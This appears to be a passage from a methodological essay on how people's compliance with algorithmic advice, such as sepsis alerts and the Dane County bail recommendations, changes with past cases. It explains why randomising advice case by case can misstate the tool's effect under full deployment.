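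Replacing the old sepsis model with the new one can change the number of alerts as well as their precision, even though the four health systems left everything else in the workflow as it was. If both versions catch the same share of sepsis cases, the more precise one raises fewer alerts. Suppose 35 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis and each version catches 21 of them. At 12% precision, the tool raises 175 alerts, and at 25% it raises 84. To change only precision, the hospital would have to set the new model's cut-off low enough to produce 175 alerts. The four systems kept calculating the old score in the background, so researchers could use their records to calculate how the number of alerts changed for the same patients.

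Another option is to compare hospitals. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, the new version's precision was 26% at Oregon Health & Science University and 25% at Emory Healthcare. Because sepsis was more common in Oregon, these figures imply alerts in about 15% of encounters there and 8% at Emory. If both used this cut-off in practice, staff in Oregon would get alerts more often, at similar precision. However, Oregon's data come from one academic centre and Emory's from six academic and community hospitals, so differences in patients and staffing could easily explain a difference in compliance.

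The advised share is the hardest to change alone. If the history terms divide by all past cases, more advice also means more high-risk predictions and more errors. The effect of the advised share on compliance is then

$$a_1 - a_2\,g - a_3\,e$$

where $a_1$ is the sensitivity to exposure. An analyst who found no effect of the advised share could not conclude that exposure has none, because the other two mechanisms might cancel it. Estimating $a_1$ requires values for $a_2$ and $a_3$ from other comparisons.

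Some laboratory experiments have isolated the effect of errors. Those by Jones and colleagues, for example, varied an AI assistant's error rate but kept the number of conversations fixed. The evidence on volume isolates its effect less well. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compares 15 participants who used default alarm thresholds with 15 who used thresholds adjusted to the patients' conditions. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them, but adjusted thresholds probably also remove the least useful alarms, so the lower volume may not be the only reason for the higher response rate.

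Nurses in *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* reported more fatigue when more of their alarms required no action. Average fatigue scores were 27.6 where such alarms made up less than 30% of the total and 35.4 where they made up more than 70%. Units with many such alarms probably have more alarms overall, so this is weak evidence about the effect of accuracy alone. None of these studies separates the effect of volume from the effect of error in real work, and neither do the primary care records that Ancker and colleagues analysed.

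### Fitting the models to records

The analysis requires a log of every case, including those in which nobody saw the advice. Singh and colleagues propose recording the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's response and action, the organisational context and the later outcome. To study the effect of past cases, a hospital also needs to record whether the clinician saw the advice, which version of the algorithm and which cut-off produced it, and when the clinician could have learned the outcome.

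Analysts should define an override by what happened to the patient, not by which button the clinician clicked. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* said they dismissed alerts for patients already being evaluated for sepsis. Counting clicks would classify these dismissals as overrides, even though the clinicians agreed with the alerts.

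Next, for each type of case $x$ and period $t$, the analyst uses unadvised cases to estimate $A_0(x,t)$, the chance that a default decision matches a recommendation that nobody saw. These cases should come from people with similar past exposure to the tool, because exposure can change defaults. If a hospital shows every alert, the closest substitute is patients just below the alert cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac's analysis of sentencing in Virginia uses a similar comparison around a cut-off. The comparison covers only patients near the cut-off, and moving the cut-off changes which patients those are.

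By the formula that links agreement to compliance, the chance that an advised decision departs from the advice is

$$P(D_i \neq R_i) = \bigl(1 - A_0(x_i,t_i)\bigr)\,(1 - J_i)$$

The analyst can therefore fit J without knowing the default in any individual case. A logistic form with all three history terms is

$$\log\frac{J_i}{1 - J_i} = \beta_0 + u_k + w_t + z_x + \beta_1 S^{\text{adv}}_i - \beta_2 S^{\text{high}}_i - \beta_3 S^{\text{err}}_i$$

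Here $u_k$ is a term for the person, $w_t$ for calendar time and $z_x$ for the type of case. Fitting the model separately to high-risk and low-risk advice is safer.

The person terms make the model compare each person's decisions with the same person's decisions at other times, so differences in baseline compliance cannot be mistaken for an effect of past cases. The calendar terms remove influences that affect everyone in the same month, such as a busy flu season. They also remove most of the effect of a new cut-off if every ward adopts it on the same day, so the records are far more useful if wards adopt it at different times.

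Such an analysis needs a lot of data. If 30% of recommendations conflict with the default, the fall in compliance from 46.4% to 40.4% raises departures from the advice from 16.1% to only 17.9% of advised cases. A simple before-and-after comparison needs about 6,800 advised cases in each period for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, even if the analyst knows the default rates exactly. If all the advice conflicts with the default, as with drug safety alerts, about 1,100 cases per period are enough to detect the fall, but attributing it to one of the mechanisms takes more.

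The error term can falsely favour the low trust model. In the 2026 validation, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A clinician who follows an alert by ordering both makes the alert more likely to count as correct. If she ignores it and nobody treats the patient, the alert counts as a false alarm even if the patient had sepsis. Wards with high compliance would then seem to have a more accurate tool, even if errors had no effect on trust. Later chart reviews by doctors would reduce this problem, because doctors can diagnose sepsis that nobody treated.

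One tool's log may also omit experiences with other tools that affect compliance. Staff interviewed for *Cardiovascular care guideline implementation in community health centers in Oregon* said that inaccurate alerts that predated the study and were unrelated to it had made them distrust all alerts. The person terms can account for distrust that exists when the data begin, but not for distrust that another tool causes later.

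Finally, the analyst has to choose between a running average and a fading memory. Suppose a clinician has decided 500 cases under the strict cut-off in the example and then 50 under the loose one. The capacity model predicts that compliance will fall by about half a percentage point with the running average and six points with a fading memory of $m = 0.9$.

To compare the two forms, the analyst can fit each to the earlier records, trying several values of $m$, and test how well it predicts later decisions. Holding out random cases would be a weaker test, because neighbouring cases have almost the same history. The comparison should include a model with no history terms. If that model predicts later decisions equally well, the analyst has no reason from these records to prefer a model with changing compliance.

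### Other reasons why compliance can fall

Even a well-measured fall in compliance may not come from fatigue or distrust. The table shows four versions of 100 conflicts between the advice and the default, and compliance is the same in three of the versions.

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 32 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 50% |
| Fatigue or distrust | 28 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 40% |
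| Less accurate algorithm | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 40% |
| More selective overriding | 32 of 40 | 8 of 60 | 40% |

Fatigue and distrust make people reject correct advice as well as wrong advice. If the algorithm has become less accurate but people's attitude hasn't changed, they still follow 80% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice, and overall compliance falls only because more of the advice is wrong. People who have learned where the algorithm fails reject more wrong advice and keep following correct advice.

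Unadvised cases help to identify the remaining explanations.

| Explanation | Sign in unadvised cases | Sign in advised cases |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate algorithm | More of the hidden recommendations are wrong | Compliance with correct and with wrong advice stays the same |
| Changing cases | The mix of case types changes | Compliance stays the same within each type |
| Better private information | Decisions become more accurate | More overrides turn out to be right |
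| More selective overriding | Accuracy stays the same | Compliance falls only for wrong advice |
| Shift in default decisions | Agreement with hidden recommendations changes | Agreement changes, but J stays the same |

Better private information and selective overriding look similar in advised cases, since both lead to more justified overrides. Decisions made without the tool can help distinguish them, because better private information, such as the result of a new bedside test, would improve those decisions too, while knowledge of the tool's weaknesses would not.

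A change in the mix of cases is easy to miss if the records describe cases too broadly. Some clinicians in the Oregon study said the alerts worked at first but became less useful once they had updated their patients' prescriptions. The remaining alerts would then mostly concern patients whose treatment the clinician had already considered and decided not to change. Compliance would fall even if the clinician's attitude to the alerts had stayed the same. An analyst could detect this with a variable for whether the clinician had already responded to the same recommendation for that patient, but not with a broad one such as "cardiovascular patient".

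Several of these changes can happen together. When an algorithm becomes less accurate, people have more wrong advice to reject, and under the low trust model they also become less willing to follow correct advice. The analyst can separate the two effects by tracking compliance with correct advice over time, because it would stay the same if only the algorithm's accuracy had fallen.

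## How case-by-case randomisation misstates the effect of advice

A randomised trial can measure compliance correctly under its own conditions and still mislead an institution about compliance under full deployment. In the Dane County trial, the Commissioner gets advice half of the time, so the results may not show the county how he would respond if he got it every time.

The usual analysis compares decisions in advised and unadvised cases and treats the difference as the effect of advice. This works only if advice in one case does not change the decision in another, which is called the no-interference assumption and is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Imai and colleagues consider it reasonable for Dane County because they analyse only each person's first arrest. That prevents advice at a person's first hearing from affecting their second, but the judge hears all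 the cases and can remember earlier cases when deciding later ones.

### Why a history term breaks the assumption

Raji and Liu prove in their Theorem 5.1 that the assumption fails whenever J depends on past advice. The theorem has two conditions. Past advice must push J in one direction only and have some actual effect on it, and the recommendation must sometimes conflict with the default decision. The proof compares two histories of the same judge:

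1. Take one advised case. In the first history, the judge saw no advice in any earlier case, and in the second, she saw it in all of them.
2. Because J depends on past advice, it differs between the two histories.
3. There is therefore some chance that she would follow the recommendation under one history but not under the other.
4. If the recommendation conflicts with her default, her final decision then differs, although the case and the advice in it are the same.

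In the linear exposure model with $b = 0.2$ and $a = 0.6$, J is 0.2 after the first history and 0.8 after the second. If 30% of recommendations conflict with the default, the judge's history changes her decision in $0.3 \times 0.6 = 18\%$ of advised cases.

This calculation assumes that each case has one random number between 0 and 1, used under both histories, and that the judge follows the advice if the number is below J. Her decisions under the two histories then differ only if the number falls between 0.2 and 0.8. If each history had its own random number, her decisions could differ even if J were constant, and that difference would have nothing to do with past cases. The proof does not state this assumption explicitly.

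In the models where compliance falls, the earlier cases must also include at least one high-risk prediction or one error. In all three models, past advice doesn't affect unadvised cases, because the judge makes her default decision in them. Raji and Liu also note that the part of SUTVA about outcomes still holds. Once the judge has decided a case, advice in earlier cases has no further effect on what the defendant does.

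### Two identical judges

To see how large the error can be, Raji and Liu compare two ways of running a trial with two identical judges. Under case-level randomisation, each judge gets advice in half of her cases. Under decision-maker-level randomisation, one judge gets advice in every case and the other in none. In both trials, half of all cases come with advice, and the analyst subtracts the average decision in cases without advice from the average in cases with it.

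A decision equals 1 for detention and 0 for release. The decision gap $d$ is the average difference between the recommended and the default decision. If the tool recommends detention in 55% of cases and the judge would order it in 25% without advice, $d$ is 0.3. A judge who sees the advice follows it with probability J, the judge's compliance, and otherwise keeps the default. J depends only on earlier cases, so it is unrelated to whether the current recommendation conflicts with the default. The average effect of advice is therefore $d$ times average compliance.

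When half of the cases are advised, the exposure model's history term averages one half, so the trial estimates $d(b + a/2)$. For a judge who receives advice on every case, the history term is 1 and the estimate is $d(b + a)$. The other models work the same way, with $g$ for the high-risk share and $e$ for the error rate.

| Model | Each judge advised in half of her cases | One judge always advised, one never | Second minus first |
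|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | $d(b + a/2)$ | $d(b + a)$ | $ad/2$ |
| Capacity constraint | $d(b - ag/2)$ | $d(b - ag)$ | $-adg/2$ |
| Low trust | $d(b - ae/2)$ | $d(b - ae)$ | $-ade/2$ |

(Readers who check the printed proofs will find a stray factor of $n/4$ near the end of each, but the final formulas are right.)

If $d = 0.3$, $b = 0.2$ and $a = 0.6$ in the exposure model, the case-level trial gives an effect of $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, or 15 additional detentions per 100 cases. The effect with advice in every case is $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$, so the trial understates it by more than a third.

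In the capacity model with $d = 0.3$, $b = 0.6$, $a = 0.3$ and $g = 0.5$, the case-level trial gives an effect of $0.3 \times 0.525 = 0.1575$, while the full-deployment effect is $0.3 \times 0.45 = 0.135$. In the low trust model with the same $b$ and $a$ and an error rate of 30%, the trial gives 0.1665 and the full-deployment effect is 0.153. In both models, the trial overstates the tool's influence in full use.

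The overstatement can be much larger than in these examples. Under the linear exposure model, a case-level trial understates the full effect by at most half, and by that much only if $b$ is zero. Under the falling models, the error has no such limit. If $a = b$, as in Raji and Liu's appendix, the trial overstates the effect by a factor of $(1 - g/2)/(1 - g)$. This factor is 1.5 when the tool flags half of all cases and 3 when it flags 80%.

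### Halfway between first use and full use

Wang and Baiocchi's distinction between immediate and global effects helps interpret the case-level estimate. The immediate effect is the effect of advice on people who have never seen it before. The global effect is the difference between giving advice in every case and giving it in none. They define both effects in terms of outcomes, but the definitions also work for decisions.

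In the exposure example, the immediate effect is $db = 0.06$ and the full-deployment effect is 0.24. The case-level estimate of 0.15 is halfway between them. In the capacity example, the estimate of 0.1575 is halfway between 0.18 and 0.135. The estimate is halfway between the two effects in all the linear models, because a person who gets advice in half of her cases has half the history that full deployment would give her.

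When a share $p$ of cases receives advice, the estimate lies a fraction $p$ of the way from the immediate effect to the full effect. In the exposure example, a trial that gives advice in 80% of cases would therefore produce an estimate of 0.204, much closer to the full effect of 0.24. But it would have fewer unadvised cases for comparison, which raises the standard error by about 25% for the same total number of cases.

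Under a threshold rule, a trial that gives a judge advice in half of her cases either measures the effect correctly or misses it entirely. If she starts to follow advice once she has seen it in 30% of her cases, the trial measures the full effect of 0.3, but if her threshold is 60%, it measures zero.

When all three influences act together, the second estimate minus the first is

$$\frac{d}{2}\,(a_1 - a_2\,g - a_3\,e)$$

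where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the sensitivities to exposure, high-risk predictions and errors. The influences can cancel, in which case the ordinary trial is right by accident. An institution that knows only the case-level estimate does not know whether to correct it upwards or downwards.

Randomising by decision-maker can still misstate the long-run effect of advice if people adapt slowly. Suppose each judge decides only 20 cases in the trial and has a fading memory with a weight of 0.9. In the exposure example, the case-level trial gives an average effect of about 0.11 and the decision-maker-level trial about 0.16. Both are well below the 0.24 that the court would eventually see, because even a fully advised judge spends much of the trial getting used to the tool.

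The formulas apply to decisions, but the error in the effect on outcomes is usually smaller. If each additional detention prevents 0.2 missed court dates, an error of 9 detentions per 100 cases becomes an error of 1.8 missed court dates.

### When the capacity and trust errors disappear

The errors in the two falling models depend on whether the history term's denominator includes cases without advice. Raji and Liu divide by all past cases, so a judge who gets advice in half of her cases has a history term of $g/2$ or $e/2$. If people respond instead to the share of flags or errors among the predictions they have seen, the term is $g$ or $e$ in both trials. The capacity example then gives $0.3 \times (0.6 - 0.3 \times 0.5) = 0.135$ whether the judge gets advice in half of her cases or in all of them. The case-level trial therefore gives the correct effect in this model, and it also does so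 in the low trust model.

For errors, this is the more plausible version, so a case-level trial may distort the effect of distrust much less than the formula suggests. The distortion remains if flags use up beds or staff time, as in the queueing model of Boutilier and colleagues, because halving the number of advised cases halves the load. It also remains in the exposure model, where the advised share itself changes compliance. In any of the models, slow learning can still distort the trial's estimate temporarily, since a person who sees half as many predictions takes longer to form an opinion of the tool.

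### How large the error could be in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues published case counts that let us apply the exposure formula to the Commissioner. In cases where he didn't see the algorithm's recommendation, it recommended cash bail for 36.5% of people and he imposed it on 25.2%, so $d$ is about 0.11. If his compliance was 19% when he received advice in half of his cases, his sensitivity can be at most 0.38. The case-level trial would then understate the full effect on cash bail by at most $0.38 \times 0.11 / 2$, or about two percentage points. The standard error of the trial's estimate is also about two percentage points.

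The decision gap is small here partly because harsh and lenient recommendations cancel out. The algorithm and the Commissioner disagreed in 30% of unadvised cases. Replacing $d$ with this conflict rate shows that the error in the effect on agreement could be as large as 5.7 points. The measured rise in agreement was 5.6 points, so the rise from giving advice in every case could be at most about twice the measured one. An analyst looking for interference should therefore study agreement rather than how often the judge imposed cash bail.

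### The dispute over the spillover test

Imai and colleagues looked for interference by checking whether the share of advised cases on one hearing date was related to the judge's decisions on the next. They could not check for interference within a day because the data do not record the order of that day's cases.

They numbered the 274 hearing dates and kept the decisions and assignments on even-numbered dates fixed. They then redrew the assignments on odd-numbered dates many times, as if by tossing a coin for each case. For each draw, they measured how strongly decisions on the even dates were related to the share of cases with advice on the date before. If the real assignments had influenced later decisions, the real data should show a stronger relationship than most of the random draws. But 71% of the draws gave a relationship at least as strong (p = 0.71), so they found no evidence of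 spillover.

Raji and Liu reply that such a test cannot detect the interference in their models. Reshuffling the order of cases leaves the average share of advised cases unchanged. J depends on this average, which hardly changes after enough cases.

The test draws new assignments instead of reordering the old ones, so the share can change a little, but the objection still holds if the judge's history is a running average. After 500 hearings, a day with seven advised cases rather than seven unadvised ones raises that average by only 1.4 percentage points, too little to have a detectable effect on the next day's decisions. If the judge's memory instead fades, with a weight of 0.9, the same day shifts the history term by 0.52. The objection then no longer holds, and comparing neighbouring days is a sensible way to look for interference.

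A more basic weakness of the test is its low statistical power. Wang and Baiocchi point out that Imai and colleagues, who designed the test, warned of this themselves. In their simulations, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting spillover only if the odds of a harsher decision were 2.72 times as high after a day with advice in every case as after a day with none. Given the Commissioner's overall cash bail rate of about 25%, that means cash bail for roughly 17% of people after a day without advice and 35% after a fully advised day, a difference of about 18 points.

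The exposure model predicts a much smaller difference. In the case most favourable to the test, the previous day alone determines the history term. With the largest plausible sensitivity, the cash bail rate in advised cases would then differ by $0.38 \times 0.11$, or about four percentage points. Only half of the cases come with advice, so the difference across all cases would be about two percentage points, roughly a ninth of what the test could reliably detect.

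A test of agreement in advised cases would be more likely to detect an effect, because the predicted difference there is up to 11 points. More data would also help. R Documentation's *Interim court event hearing date* states that the public data contain only half of the trial's observations, and that the researchers use them to illustrate methods rather than to draw substantive conclusions. But doubling the number of cases reduces the smallest detectable effect by only about 30%, which is not enough for the original test to detect the predicted effect.

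Raji and Liu's next-day correlation does not contradict the spillover test result, because they correlated the advised share with agreement, while Imai and colleagues studied how harsh the decisions were. The trial gives no good evidence for or against interference.

### What the simulations add

Raji and Liu also ran simulations on the Dane County data. They divided the real cases among two or three imaginary judges without changing which cases came with advice. They then replaced the decisions in the advised cases with their models' predictions and recorded how much the estimated effect of advice differed from the original trial's estimate.

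In the exposure simulations with two judges, either each judge received half of the advised cases or one judge received all of them. With three judges, the split was either equal or 60%, 30% and 10%. Since each judge had a third of all cases, under the unequal split they saw advice in about 90%, 45% and 15% of their own cases.

The estimate changed most when one of two judges received all the advice, and less when the advice was split unequally among three judges. The linear formula predicts this without simulation. Average compliance in advised cases is $b + 0.5a$ with an equal split, $b + 0.69a$ with the unequal three-judge split and $b + a$ when one judge sees all the advice.

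The assignment of cases changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but made little difference for white men. The data include only 154 non-white women. The judge imposed cash bail on 17 of the 81 whose cases came without advice and 6 of the 73 whose cases came with it, a drop of about 13 percentage points. That drop could not be ten times larger, so the factor presumably compares the changes in different scenarios. The simulated judges also respond to all groups of defendants in the same way. The simulated effects differ between groups because the gap between recommendations and real decisions differs, and in a group this small, part of that gap is due to chance.

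Using the Commissioner's real decisions as defaults causes a further distortion. He had already followed some of the recommendations in advised cases, so the defaults conflict with the recommendations in 24.5% of those cases, compared with 30% of cases without advice. The imaginary judges therefore have fewer decisions that following the advice would change.

Raji and Liu's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether a lower cut-off for high-risk scores reduces or increases the effect of advice in the capacity simulations. Each could be right for a different version of the model. Suppose that a lower cut-off raises the share of people flagged from 30% to 60%, that the judge would detain 25% by default and that half of the cases come with advice. In the linear version with $a = b = 0.6$, the effect rises from about 0.03 to 0.15, because the additional recommendations to detain outweigh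 the fall in compliance. In the threshold version with a cut-off of 0.2, compliance drops from 1 to 0 and the effect falls from 0.05 to zero. This is only a possible explanation, which could be checked against the figures for both versions or the public replication code.

In the low-trust simulations, Raji and Liu made the tool more accurate by correcting wrong recommendations. According to the appendix, the first step corrects only 10% of them. That would raise accuracy by about five percentage points, which makes the reported jump from 54% to 67% even harder to explain.

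They conclude from a simulation that low accuracy leads to an underestimate of the effect of advice. The simulation compares tools of different accuracy, so this does not contradict their formula, which compares two trials of the same tool and shows that a case-level trial overestimates the effect when errors reduce trust. If people follow a less accurate tool less often, its effect really is smaller, and a trial that finds a smaller effect is not underestimating it.

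Correcting the recommendations changes how often the tool recommends cash bail, as well as trust in the tool. About 28% of the people in the data committed a new crime, so a tool that predicted new crime perfectly would recommend cash bail for about 28% of them rather than about 36%. The decision gap would shrink from about 0.11 to about 0.02, which would reduce the average effect on decisions even if trust stayed the same.

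These simulations all assume that compliance changes with past cases, so they are not evidence about real judges. Raji and Liu describe them as numerical illustrations. Their code also tests whether the differences are statistically significant, but this adds little, because running a simulation more times can make almost any simulated difference significant.

### Randomising people instead of cases

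Randomising by decision-maker measures the full-deployment effect directly if the trial lasts long enough for people to adapt. It still requires what Wang and Baiocchi call partial interference, the assumption that a person's decisions depend on their own past advice but not on advice given to their colleagues. This assumption could fail if judges discuss the tool with each other.

The main drawback of randomising judges instead of cases is lower precision, because judges differ. Suppose a court randomises 20 judges, ten to each group, and their usual cash bail rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Differences between the judges alone then give the estimate a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many cases each judge hears. If randomising cases misstates the effect by at most two points, as in Dane County, a case-level trial will usually come closer to the truth.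 If it misstates the effect by nine points, as in the exposure example, randomising judges is clearly better.

A court can also randomise the share of cases in which each judge gets advice. Raji and Liu point out that economists already do something similar in labour markets by randomly varying the proportion of job seekers who receive help. In the exposure example, judges with advice in 25% of their cases would follow 35% of conflicting advice, and those with advice in 75% would follow 65%. The difference between the groups gives the sensitivity, which a trial cannot estimate if every judge gets advice in the same share of cases.

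Wang and Baiocchi propose varying the timing of advice instead. Some people get advice throughout, some never do, and the rest start or stop at random times. Researchers can then measure the habituation effect, which matters to a court deciding whether to trust the results of a short pilot.
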